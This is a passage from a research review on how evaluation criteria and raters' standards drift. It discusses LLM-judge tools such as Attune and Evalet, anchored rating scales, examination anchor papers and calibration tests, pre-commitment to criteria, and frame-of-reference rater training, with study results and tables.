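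When the judge scored texts separately, the most common change was to make a criterion more specific (37% of changes). One participant first asked that the invitation be inclusive, then specified words such as "holiday" and "festive". Another 18% of changes were switches to a different judge. Other changes included simplifying the scale, adding exclusions and making a criterion more general.

More specific criteria often improved agreement on the texts at hand but were less useful for other texts. One participant required a good summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh and give its price and date. That criterion suits an article about the auction of the dress but cannot be applied to a summary of anything else, an example of the overfitting that Szymanski and colleagues describe. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people several articles, each with several summaries, while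 they write their criteria.

Participants also disagreed about what the criteria meant. Some thought an inclusive invitation should mention every holiday, while others thought it should mention none. One judged inclusiveness by whether the suggested gifts cost less than $40. Repeated grading might make each participant more consistent without reducing the disagreement between them.

Some participants changed their expected result, rather than the criterion, after reading the judge's explanation. One said that the judge was more accurate than they were on their own criterion and had revealed gaps in a quick assessment. The judge may well have been right, but agreement would also rise if participants were just deferring to a persuasive explanation. Since participants stopped when they were satisfied, high agreement at the end is weak evidence that the criteria were good. A fairer test would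 have participants grade new texts before seeing the judge's verdict.

This kind of revision is not criteria drift in the strict sense, because it is prompted by the judge's response rather than by the items. EvalGen's participants also saw the results of automatic checks on their outputs, so some of their revisions may have had the same cause.

### Criteria drawn from the whole batch

Attune, a newer tool that Chopra, Shankar and colleagues present in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), sets criteria only after an LLM has compared many of the items. The user supplies a task and a range of scores. The LLM then compares pairs of items, such as two student essays, and gives its reasons for preferring one or calling a tie. Attune merges these reasons into a list of criteria and checks every item against each criterion.

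Attune then converts the comparisons into scores. The comparisons may contradict one another, for example when the LLM ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. No set of scores can satisfy all three, so Attune looks for the scores that violate as few comparisons as possible, counting a violated tie as two violations. It then summarises the scores as rules, such as "patients who are unresponsive get a 4". The user can correct a score, change a rule, add or remove criteria, or ask for a different distribution of scores. If the user sets an item's score, Attune keeps that score when it recalculates the others.

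Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with ordinary scoring prompts that a program called GEPA had improved using the same guidance. The table shows how often each method's score exactly matched the experts' score for 86 patients in a simulated emergency, 500 essays and 500 products in search results.

| Guidance | Patients: prompt | Patients: Attune | Essays: prompt | Essays: Attune | Products: prompt | Products: Attune |
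|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 36% | 60% | 12% | 18% | 54% | 56% |
| One example per score | 46% | 63% | 31% | 43% | 54% | 57% |
| Correct distribution of scores | 44% | 58% | 46% | 61% | 52% | 64% |
| Written rubric | 78% | 86% | 41% | 58% | 56% | 62% |

Attune was more accurate in all 12 comparisons. But for the patients, a written rubric made more difference than the choice of method. The rubric raised Attune's accuracy from 60% to 86% and the prompt's from 36% to 78%, so the prompt with a rubric did better than Attune without one. The criteria that the LLM found by comparing patients evidently missed part of the clinicians' rules. For essays and products, the correct distribution of scores helped Attune slightly more than the rubric did, although a user would rarely know that distribution in advance.

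Chopra and colleagues also watched eight specialists in fields such as medicine, law and education use Attune for 35 to 40 minutes. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. After this first check, participants rarely returned to the list. One participant, who was scoring essays, liked having criteria based on the whole set of essays, because with no rubric or a ready-made one "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays".

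This looks like evidence that criteria can settle, but the participants' standards kept changing in other ways. One asked Attune to give less weight to the number of examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning. Attune had no direct way to edit a criterion's definition, so several people deleted a criterion and added it again with new wording. The names of the criteria can therefore stay the same while their definitions and weights change a good deal.

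Participants may also have trusted the list too readily. Three of them added a criterion and, when Attune matched no items to it, took this as a sign that the original list was complete. But an LLM that misapplied the new criterion could have produced the same result. Attune also derives its criteria only from features present in the items, so if every answer in a batch lacks a necessary safety warning, comparing the answers will probably not reveal the omission. A person who wrote criteria beforehand might have thought of the warning, as Szymanski and colleagues' experts thought of follow-up questions.

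### Whether later judgments are better

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another. They read the answers literally at first and paid more attention to references in the second round. But they tended to trust an answer because it had many sources, without consistently checking whether those sources were genuine or relevant.

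*Evalet* (2025) tests revised criteria more directly. Participants rewrote criteria to correct particular mistakes by an LLM judge. The researchers then collected new outputs on which the judge made common mistakes under the original criteria, and had it regrade them under each participant's version. They ran every grading three times because the judge's answers varied. Unlike EvalGen's user study and Szymanski and colleagues' study, this tests revisions on outputs that the participants had not seen. But it measures only whether a revision fixes mistakes the researchers chose, and a developer may care about others.

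In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. The participants gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. Six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, written by people, was the same both times, but the participants did not know it would return. The EvalGen sessions did not include this kind of blind repetition.

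The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher on average the second time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual scores varied much more, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 means identical scores) of only 0.59. The researchers calculated that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from ordinary inconsistency. The weights that participants gave to the eight qualities, estimated from all their ratings, stayed stable. The quality of the ideas they had just read did not reliably predict their score for the repeated idea.

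Between the two rating sessions, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM judge to match the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second session. The apparent improvement in those ideas disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. They warn that a system tuned to one set of human ratings may only fit a temporary standard. The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on a single idea that people rated inconsistently, so the researchers could have missed a real improvement.

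The results suggest that overall scores can fluctuate while priorities stay much the same, at least over a few weeks. But the form listed eight qualities and had no place to add another, so the study could easily have missed the kind of change that EvalGen's participants described.

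## Trials of written anchors and of criteria fixed in advance

Employers and examination boards usually try to keep standards steady by writing them down, with examples, before scoring begins. In performance appraisal, the best-known method is the behaviourally anchored rating scale, which the psychologists Smith and Kendall introduced in 1963. It places short descriptions of behaviour, called anchors, beside points on the scale, so that a supervisor can compare an employee's behaviour with these descriptions rather than with a private idea of "good" or with the behaviour of the last employee reviewed.

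### How to build an anchored scale

The anchors come from people who know the job. *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors* (Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues, 1994) describes the procedure. In seven workshops, 93 supervisors spent about two and a half hours writing "critical incidents", short accounts of something effective or ineffective that a supervisor had done. The workshop leaders asked them to describe what the person actually did, the background and the consequences. The workshops produced 841 incidents.

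Three psychologists then separately sorted about 350 of the incidents into categories, compared their results and agreed on a list. They tried the list on about 250 more, noted which did not fit, changed the categories and applied the new ones to the rest. Other groups of supervisors then placed each incident in a category and rated how effective the behaviour was. This step is called "retranslation", after the practice of checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. Incidents that people place and rate consistently can become anchors. Sadacca and colleagues produced 13 scales, which they tried out on 53 supervisors.

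In this invented example, 20 people re-sort five incidents that the first group had filed under "resolving conflict", and rate each from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent).

| What the manager did | People who filed it under "resolving conflict" | Average rating | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard both sides of a quarrel about holidays and got them to agree on dates | 18 | 6.1 | 0.6 | Anchor for 6 |
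| Told both employees to settle it by Friday, then checked that they had | 17 | 4.1 | 0.8 | Anchor for 4 |
| Moved one of them to another office without talking to either | 16 | 2.2 | 0.7 | Anchor for 2 |
| Joked about the quarrel in a team meeting | 17 | 3.5 | 2.1 | Dropped, because people disagree about how good it was |
| Wrote a holiday policy to prevent further quarrels | 9 | 5.6 | 0.7 | Dropped, because many filed it under "planning" |

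The finished scale has three anchors. A supervisor decides which one a manager's conduct most resembles, and can give a 3 or a 5 for conduct that falls between anchors. The anchors should make it harder for the supervisor's thresholds to move, because the description of a 4 is the same for the last manager as for the first. They also narrow the meaning of the criterion. But if nobody wrote an incident about a manager who settles quarrels by lying to both sides, the anchors give no guidance on how to rate one.

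### What comparisons of rating forms found

The work of writing anchors does not guarantee better ratings. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compared a scale of Smith and Kendall's type with a simpler numbered one. Raters using the anchored scale agreed slightly better and were slightly more confident, but they were more lenient and distinguished less well between employees. The paper suggests that anchored scales may lose some of their value in a new setting, where the raters did not help to write them and some of the anchors may not suit the job.

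Specific anchors can also be hard to match with what a rater has seen. A manager being rated may have done nothing resembling any of the anchors, or may have done things that match two of them. The rater then has to use their own criteria to infer what the manager would probably do, or to decide which of the two acts matters more.

Training affects how well a form works. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) randomly assigned 144 students to six groups, who rated videotaped managers dealing with a problem subordinate. Half used scales with seven anchors for each quality. The others used behavioural observation scales, recording how many times a manager had done each of 24 things. For each form, one group learned how effective various behaviours were, another practised spotting and counting behaviours, and a third had no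 relevant training.

On the anchored scales, the students who had learned about effectiveness were the most accurate, followed by those who had practised counting. Training therefore still helped when the scale had written anchors. On the observation scales, which required students to count, only practice in counting helped.

Counting may not avoid thresholds altogether. The lecture experiments found contrast effects even in reports of how often something had happened. In Pulakos's study, ten experts agreed unanimously on 76% of the counts, but they worked from scripts of the tapes, which most raters do not have.

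In 1980 Landy and Farr reviewed research on performance rating, including, as Landy later recalled, hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, they found no unequivocal evidence in favour of any one format and proposed a moratorium on research comparing formats. The National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991) credits their review with first making the case for moving away from the study of scales. Many psychologists concluded that changing the form alone does little to improve ratings.

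Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, dispute that conclusion because most of the older studies judged a rating form by how few rating "errors" it produced, such as leniency (scores that seem too high) and halo (similar scores on every quality). These errors are only weakly related to accuracy, and some studies have found that ratings with more of them were more accurate.

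Suppose four good employees have target scores of 4, 4, 5 and 5 out of 5. One form produces those ratings, and another produces 3, 3, 4 and 4. The second form looks less lenient because its average is 3.5 instead of 4.5, but every rating on it is wrong. The lower leniency of the simple numbered scale is therefore not necessarily an advantage. A further problem is that more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 defined and calculated these errors inconsistently, as *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) found.

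The older comparisons therefore do not establish that anchors are useless. Measures of leniency and halo from a single occasion also do not show whether anchors slow drift, because testing that requires ratings of the same items at different times.

More recent work is more favorable to anchors. Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) report in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview Performance* that anchored scales in job interviews are associated with more reliable ratings, better predictions and less bias. Other differences could partly explain this association, since employers who write anchors may also plan their questions better.

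### Definitions and examples on the form

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard through practice items and target scores, but it takes time, and a company that collects ratings from each manager's boss and subordinates would have to train many people. Hoffman and colleagues therefore put some of the training's content on the rating form and tested the result, which they called a frame-of-reference scale.

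The form defines each quality and gives examples of effective and ineffective behaviour. Under "problem solving", an effective manager gathers relevant information and recognises the key issues, while an ineffective one decides too early or confuses the details. The rater then scores several statements, such as one about whether the manager considers more than one solution. The examples are not tied to particular scores, unlike the anchors on Smith and Kendall's scales.

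In the first study, bosses and subordinates rated managers who were about to start an executive business degree. They used an ordinary form for 131 managers in 2004 and 2005, and the new form for 190 managers from 2006 to 2008. Hoffman and colleagues analysed the 25 statements about seven qualities that appeared on both forms. They used a statistical model to divide the variation in ratings into parts reflecting the quality being rated, whether a boss or subordinates gave the rating, and error.

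| | Ordinary form | Form with definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variation due to the quality being rated | 19% | 31% |
| Variation due to who gave the rating | 32% | 30% |
| Error | 50% | 40% |
| Average correlation between qualities, ignoring minus signs | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Raters seem to have distinguished the seven qualities better with the new form. For instance, the estimated correlation between participative leadership and conflict management was 0.99 on the ordinary form, where the ratings hardly separated the two, and 0.54 on the new form. Of the raters who used the new form, 87% agreed that the definitions and examples had helped.

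However, the managers in the two groups enrolled in different years, and the university had also changed other parts of the form. The estimates for the ordinary form are also odd, because ten of its 21 correlations between qualities are negative. This would mean, for example, that managers who involve others in decisions tend to be less sensitive to people. Such anomalies make the exact size of the improvement doubtful, although Hoffman and colleagues note that they are common in this kind of model.

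In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 151 students to use the form with examples, to have frame-of-reference training with an ordinary form, or to do neither. All three groups got definitions of five qualities and a checklist of behaviours, so the first group's form differed only in its examples. Everyone rated two videotaped managers, one fairly effective and one fairly ineffective, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three trained assessors had agreed on target scores.

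Students with the examples were more accurate overall than those with neither examples nor training, and about as accurate as trained students. Their average distance from the targets in overall level was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the trained group and 0.71 for the group with neither. On a measure of how well ratings followed the pattern of the targets, where higher is better, the group with examples scored 1.03, the trained group 0.92 and the group with neither 0.62. The difference between the examples group and the trained group on this second measure was not significant.

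This pattern makes sense if examples clarify a criterion more than they fix its thresholds. A rater can learn what to look for from a description of good and bad problem solving, but not whether a fairly good manager deserves a 3.5 or a 4. The training showed raters where the thresholds are, through practice ratings and an explanation of the correct scores. Hoffman and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the result comes from one experiment with two tapes.

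The paper describes its effects as small to moderate and still recommends full training for organisations that can afford it. The students rated only two managers, and did so immediately. The experiment therefore shows that examples on a form can improve accuracy, but not that they would keep a rater's standard constant over a hundred items.

### Anchor papers and calibration tests

Examination boards use whole answers as anchors. Before the main scoring, a committee of experienced teachers and examiners meets for "range-finding". The members read a varied sample of students' answers and score each one independently. They then discuss each answer they scored differently until they agree on a score or set the answer aside. The committee often finds that the rubric is unclear and may reword it.

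Some of the agreed answers become anchor papers, which raters keep beside them as examples of each score. Others become practice papers, which trainers discuss with the raters. Others form a qualifying set, which raters must score accurately enough before they can start rating. Boards may also give a short calibration test before each session and mix papers that already have target scores into the day's work.

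An anchor paper contains more information than a line on a rating form. It can show how a lively argument makes up for clumsy sentences, a kind of combination that Sadler thinks a list of criteria cannot capture. But raters may also take the wrong feature of the anchors as a standard. If every anchor for the top score is long, for example, they may start to reward length.

Borderline anchors are especially important for keeping thresholds steady. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with invented shapes, clear examples did not stop thresholds from shifting. A paper that only just earned a 4 might do more, because it shows where a 3 becomes a 4. But raters in a hurry may not look at their anchors very often.

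A short calibration test measures a rater imprecisely. Suppose raters must match the target score on at least 7 of 10 papers. A rater who matches 80% of papers in the long run has an 88% chance of passing, but one who matches only 60% still has a 38% chance. With 40 papers and a pass mark of 28, the chances are 96% and 13%. The longer test is much better at telling these two raters apart, but giving it every morning would take up a good part of the day's scoring time.

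The papers in the test may also be easier to score than the rest. Committees choose papers whose scores they can agree on, so a rater who matches the agreed scores on 80% of them will probably do worse on papers that experts would disagree on. A test also needs papers from the whole scale, whereas the real work may consist mostly of weak essays. In the laboratory, a change in the mix was enough to move people's thresholds, so a rater can pass the test and apply a different standard a few hours later.

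Research on raters at work gives further reasons to doubt that passing a test once guarantees much about later scoring. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey found that classroom observers' severity changed a great deal in their first days of observation. Taplin and Reid's student observers agreed better with the prepared codings in sessions they knew someone would check. Raters may likewise take more care over a test than over ordinary papers, so unannounced check papers should measure their ordinary scoring more accurately.

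A rater's test result probably also becomes less informative during a break from scoring, much as estimates of raters' severity in the medical licensing examination went out of date within months. A board could check this by giving returning raters the same test before and after refresher training and comparing the results with their accuracy on hidden check papers.

### Standards that come from examples

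Anchored scales and range-finding are often taken as models of setting criteria before scoring. In both, people fix the criteria before the scoring that counts, but only after looking at many examples and deriving the standard from them.

The psychologists who built the Army's scales experienced something like criteria drift themselves. They had a list of 25 performance factors from earlier work, but they planned to base the categories on the incidents. When new incidents did not fit, they changed the number and definitions of the categories. EvalGen's users did much the same, but their grades already counted. No supervisor's rating depended on how the psychologists had sorted the first 350 incidents.

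This makes the disagreement between examination boards and developers smaller than it seems. A developer could follow the boards' practice by grading one batch of outputs to find out what matters, writing the criteria down, discarding the grades and scoring a fresh batch. The first batch's grades would not have to be consistent, because nobody would use them.

A fixed standard still has gaps, because even a large sample of essays can miss a rare fault. If 50,000 students sit the examination, a fault that occurs in 1% of essays will appear in about 500 of them. If each rater decides alone how to score it, their standards may diverge. A supervisor can prevent this by making one ruling for all raters, but that still changes the criteria after scoring has begun.

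The procedures also filter out difficult cases, because retranslation drops incidents that people classify or rate differently, such as the manager's joke in the invented example. This makes the anchors clear, but raters will disagree again when a real manager makes a joke like that. Part of the good agreement seen while the scale is being built therefore comes from this selection. The anchors offer little help with cases like the ones dropped, which is where raters will most need their own judgment.

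Standards built from examples also depend on the examples remaining typical. When an anchored scale was moved to a new workplace, the numbered scale did better in some respects. An examination board faces a similar problem if students start to write differently, as do developers whenever they change the prompt or the model. A procedure that takes 93 supervisors and seven workshops makes sense if the job will be much the same in five years, but not for a chatbot that will change next month.

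### Committing to criteria before seeing the candidate

In some experiments, people commit to criteria before they learn a fact that might influence them. In a 2005 study by Uhlmann and Cohen, participants assessed men and women for jobs such as police chief. They described male and female applicants with the same record in much the same way, but changed their minds about what the job required. They gave more weight to toughness if the man was tough, and to communication if he was a good communicator. They did not adjust the criteria in this way for women.

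A single candidate was enough to change the weight participants gave the criteria. In a further experiment, participants had to commit to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that people had been adjusting the criteria to justify a choice they already preferred.

The finding has influenced practice. Culpepper and White-Lewis, who studied academic hiring, cite it when describing the rubrics that many American universities require search committees to use. The premise is that committees apply their criteria more fairly with a rubric than by instinct.

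But the original effect did not hold up in a larger study. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the first of the 2005 experiments together with part of a later one. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on which criteria participants considered important. Men now favoured the female candidates by 0.13 standard deviations, although 184 of the 194 researchers who made forecasts had expected men to discriminate against women. Women had no consistent preference.

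Tierney and colleagues consider several explanations. Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, and participants may have guessed the study's purpose and tried not to look sexist. Those who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women. The original samples were also small, so the first result may have been partly or wholly due to chance.

The replication did not include the commitment experiment, so it does not show that commitment fails. It does remove much of the reason to expect a benefit in this setting, because it did not find the bias that commitment was meant to prevent. One result suggests that criteria can still shift to favour a preferred candidate. Participants who considered themselves especially objective gave more weight to the qualities that the female candidate happened to have. But this appeared only in part of the sample and in the opposite direction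 to the original finding.

Better evidence for commitment comes from Ebersole (2019), *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, in which parents and people who expected to become parents evaluated studies comparing day care with care at home. One study assigned children to a type of care at random, and the other used statistics to match similar children. Some participants said which method they considered more valid before learning the results, while others learned the results first.

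Those who knew the results tended to criticise the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. This tendency disappeared among those who had committed first, who also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. The sample was large, and Ebersole had registered the predictions in advance. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and report that the bias followed what people already believed rather than what they hoped to hear. Parents who used day care but thought home care was better still favoured the studies that supported home care.

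Commitment therefore seems able to stop people from choosing a criterion because of the verdict it will produce. A teacher, for example, might decide how much style matters before she learns that her best student writes badly. However, the participants only chose between methods that the researchers had described. They did not have to think of criteria themselves, and nothing they read later could reveal a quality missing from the list. Commitment will also make people stick more closely to a poor criterion.

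Committing to criteria also does not fix the threshold for each grade. A teacher can decide that argument will count for 60% of the mark and keep to that weight, but gradually expect a better argument for a 4. In the dot experiments, even a cash bonus for consistency did not stop thresholds from drifting.

Hiding identities may prevent bias towards particular people as effectively as committing to criteria early. Participants in the 2005 experiment committed before they knew the applicant's gender. A teacher who marks anonymous essays is in a similar position throughout, because if she discovers a new criterion midway, she does not know whom it will help. But hiding names does not work when the bias comes from the content, such as an essay's political conclusion. She would then have to decide what counts as a good argument before she reads which side the student takes.

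## Trials of frame-of-reference training

Raters who are given only written anchors must work out for themselves how to apply them. Frame-of-reference training adds a teacher, who has raters score practice items and then explains the scores that experts gave. Psychologists developed it around 1980, after an earlier kind of training had made ratings look better without making them more accurate.

### Training against rating errors

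The earlier kind, rater error training, taught people to recognise suspicious patterns in their own ratings, such as leniency, halo and central tendency. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) describes how researchers lost confidence in it. In a 1978 experiment by Bernardin, 80 students rated their instructors, and those with more training showed fewer of these patterns. Two years later, Bernardin and Pence compared the ratings of 72 students with scores they took to be correct. Students trained to avoid leniency and halo showed less of both but were less accurate than students with no training.

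A likely reason is that error training teaches raters what a set of ratings should look like, regardless of how the employees performed. Suppose an employee deserves a 4 for both planning and tact. A rater who has learned to distrust equal scores may change one of them to a 3, which removes the apparent halo effect but makes that score wrong.

Knowing about biases also does little to prevent them. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud gave error training to one group in a Spanish trial with 85 students (*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, 2019). The group's average score on a test about biases rose from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, but its ratings of an employee were 0.7 points from the experts' on a nine-point scale before training and 0.8 points afterwards.

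One older programme had more success. Raczynski reports that Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975) used videotaped job interviews and group discussion to teach raters about four errors, including contrast, the bias found in the lecture experiments. Six months later, the raters assessed four candidates, each designed to induce one of the errors. The test had two versions, which differed in some of the misleading details. Untrained raters' average scores differed between the versions for three of the four candidates, but trained raters' scores did not differ reliably for any. Practice in spotting an influence may therefore reduce its effect for months. However, the researchers did not compare the scores with experts' scores, and only one candidate tested contrast, so the study provides little evidence about that error in particular.

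Bernardin advocated error training until 1981, when he and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training instead. As Rosales Sánchez and colleagues summarise it, participants first work out what a job requires from its description. They then rate a fictitious employee, justify their ratings, and discuss how these differ from the correct ones, which the trainer provides. Stamovlis (1990) reports in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* that Bernardin and Buckley expected raters with idiosyncratic standards to benefit most.

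### What happens in a session

*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) combined four studies that used the same procedure, with 3 to 10 students per session. The trainer told the students that they would rate managers on five qualities: analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity. The students read the rating scales while the trainer read the definitions and anchors aloud. The trainer then discussed behaviour that illustrated different levels of each quality.

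*Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman, 2008), a dissertation that used this procedure, describes it in more detail. The trainer contrasts behaviour that deserves a 2 with behaviour that deserves a 4 on the same quality. Students also practise matching behaviours to qualities. For example, stating the purpose of a meeting and asking for the employee's views both belong under leadership.

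The trainees then watch a practice video of a manager who does some things well and others badly, and rate the manager on each quality. The trainer writes the ratings on a board for the group to discuss, then explains which score the manager should have received on each quality and why. The session takes about 45 minutes. A control group spends the same time hearing the definitions and watching a general video about performance appraisal. Both groups then rate new videos on a scale from 1 to 5.

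The explanation of the target score can correct mistakes about both the meaning of a criterion and its thresholds. Suppose a student gives the manager in the practice video a 4 for decisiveness because he spoke firmly, while the experts gave him a 2 because he ended the meeting without deciding anything. The student learns that a firm tone doesn't count as decisiveness here, and how many points to deduct for a missing decision.

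### How much accuracy improves

In *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt reviewed 29 studies to compare four kinds of rater training. Raters given frame-of-reference training were on average 0.83 standard deviations more accurate (d = 0.83) than raters given control training or none. If accuracy follows a normal curve, the average rater with frame-of-reference training was more accurate than about 80% of raters without it.

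In *Rater training revisited* (2012), Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated the review with over four times as many studies and found a smaller average effect (d = 0.50). An effect of that size would put the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of raters without the training. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, Roch and colleagues suggested that the two reviews differed in sample size, in the number of effects they included and in how their studies measured accuracy. The later figure is the better guide because it draws on many more studies, and it is still a substantial improvement for a short course.

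Roch and colleagues also found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. The table explains the five measures of accuracy that researchers commonly use and gives Gorman's results for 73 trained and 71 untrained students. Lower values are better for the first four measures, and higher values are better for the last.

| Measure | What it compares with the experts' scores | Trained | Untrained |
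|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The rater's overall average | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Differential elevation | The differences between managers' averages | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Stereotype accuracy | The differences between the averages for each quality | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Differential accuracy | Each manager's particular strengths and weaknesses | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Borman's differential accuracy | How the managers compare with one another on each quality | 1.07 | 0.44 |

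In Roch and colleagues' review, Borman's measure appeared to improve most, along with accuracy about what the person being rated had done. To calculate Borman's measure, a researcher takes one quality at a time and finds the correlation r between a rater's scores for the managers and the experts' scores. The researcher then transforms each correlation and averages the results:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

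Gorman's averages of 0.44 and 1.07 correspond to correlations of about 0.41 and 0.79. But a correlation doesn't measure how far a rater's scores are from the experts'. If the experts give three managers 2, 3 and 5, a rater who gives them 1, 2 and 4 has a perfect correlation with the experts but is a point too severe every time. Borman's measure therefore cannot detect a uniform change in severity, the kind of drift examination boards most often look for. Elevation can detect it, and it improved about as strongly as Borman's measure in Gorman's trial, where training accounted for 32% of the variation between students in elevation and 29% in Borman's measure.

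Gorman also reports the average rating for each of the five qualities in each of four managers, which allows 20 comparisons between the groups. Trained students' ratings varied less from person to person in all 20, but their average was closer to the experts' score in only 11. For example, the experts scored one weak manager 3.5 for sensitivity, while the trained students' average was 2.8 and the untrained students' average was 3.7.

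Frame-of-reference training can still make individual raters more accurate. If one untrained rater gives a manager a 2 and another gives a 5, their average may be right although neither score is. An employer who has only one rating for each employee will therefore gain more from training than one who averages many.

In a pooled analysis of 471 students, Gorman and colleagues found that training mainly lowered the ratings of a weak manager and made almost no difference to those of a good one. They conclude that training helps people recognise poor performance, and suggest adding more practice examples of it. But the weak manager's target scores are identical to those of a weak manager in Gorman's dissertation, where the trained students were too harsh. Their average rating was further from the target than the untrained students' on four of the five qualities, so lower ratings after training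 are not necessarily more accurate. Practising mostly on poor performances could also shift raters' thresholds, as feedback on a lopsided mix did in the dot experiments.

### Whether training changes standards or only scores

Trained raters might produce better scores just by copying the trainer's examples, so Gorman tested whether training also changes "performance schemas", the mental structures people use to organise information about performance. Before and after training, students rated how similar the two behaviours were in each of the 105 possible pairs of 15 descriptions. Three experts rated the same pairs.

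Multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, turns such ratings into a map on which similar behaviours lie close together. On an untrained student's map, asking for an employee's views might lie near showing sympathy, while on the experts' map it lies near stating the purpose of the meeting. Gorman scored how closely each student's map matched the experts' map, from 0 to 1. The trained group's average rose from 0.87 to 0.90, while the control group's stayed at 0.87. Gorman and Rentsch (2009) published this work in a journal of applied psychology as *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*.

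The rise of 0.03 was large relative to the variation between students (d = 0.90). It looks small because the students already agreed closely with the experts. The rise is evidence of something like gamma change, in which people redefine what they are rating, except that here the trainer causes it deliberately. But the maps show only which behaviours a person thinks belong together, not whether people's thresholds match. Two people with identical maps could still disagree about whether a manager's leadership deserves a 3 or a 4.

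The new schemas also explain only a little of the gain in accuracy. Students took a simple test in which they matched behaviours to qualities. After Gorman accounted for their scores on this test, the match between maps explained a further 5% of the variation in Borman's measure and 3% in elevation. It explained no further variation reliably in the other three measures.

Comments that raters make while scoring are more direct evidence than Gorman's maps that training changes what raters pay attention to. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis (2014) had 20 experienced English teachers score recorded answers from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and explain some of their decisions aloud. After training, the teachers talked more about how well speakers had developed the topic, which the training had specifically covered. But the teachers may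 also have learned which reasons the researcher expected to hear.

### Practice or teaching

Because a training session combines several activities, a successful trial does not show which of them helps. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated them and used a more demanding control group than earlier trials had. Repeated rating practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. Teaching about standards increased agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Similarly, in Gorman's 20 comparisons, trained students' ratings became more alike, but their average did not consistently get closer to the targets.

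An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback* (Cesare and Dickinson, 1995) randomly assigned 99 students to either frame-of-reference training, in which an expert thought aloud, or no training. Within each group, students rated zero, one or three practice videos. The next day, everyone rated seven videotaped role plays. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings, but the number of practice videos made no difference.

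The two results may be compatible. Cesare and Dickinson's outline of the course includes target scores and a group discussion for a demonstration video, which came before the practice videos. So even trainees who had no practice videos received some feedback, in a session that lasted three and a half hours. Extra practice may add little after that. The experiment also had only 11 students in each combination of training and practice, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

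If making ratings improves accuracy by itself, raters will keep improving early in their real work, and this drift will give the people they score first the least accurate marks. Boards could reduce this problem by giving raters more practice papers before the scores count. If the teaching matters most, a longer explanation of the standard would be a better use of the time.

### How long the effect lasts

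In Roch and O'Sullivan's *Frame of reference rater training issues* (2003), training improved accuracy even when raters waited two weeks before rating. In *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016), Gorman and Rentsch tested people immediately after training and again after two weeks in which they did not use it. Trained people's ratings and schemas were still closer to the experts' than those of a control group. Gorman and Rentsch say this supports the theory that the trainer's standard replaces the rater's old one. Training could instead have left the old standard in place, and raters might return to it when they are tired or meet an item unlike the training examples.

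Rosales Sánchez and colleagues followed participants for a month. The table shows how far participants' ratings of an employee's main tasks, on a scale from 1 to 9, were from the experts' score. The combined programme added training about errors and observation to the frame-of-reference course.

| Group | Before training | After training | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: frame-of-reference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
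| Students: combined programme | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Students: no training | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Employees: frame-of-reference | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Employees: combined programme | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Employees: no training | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The gains seem to have lasted, but among the 42 employees, only those who took the combined programme were significantly more accurate than those who had no training. The researchers formed the groups partly according to when people were available, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experts' score was 4.9, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so a rater who became more cautious and stayed near the middle would seem to have become more accurate. Participants saw the same samples of work each time, though in a different order and with different actors.

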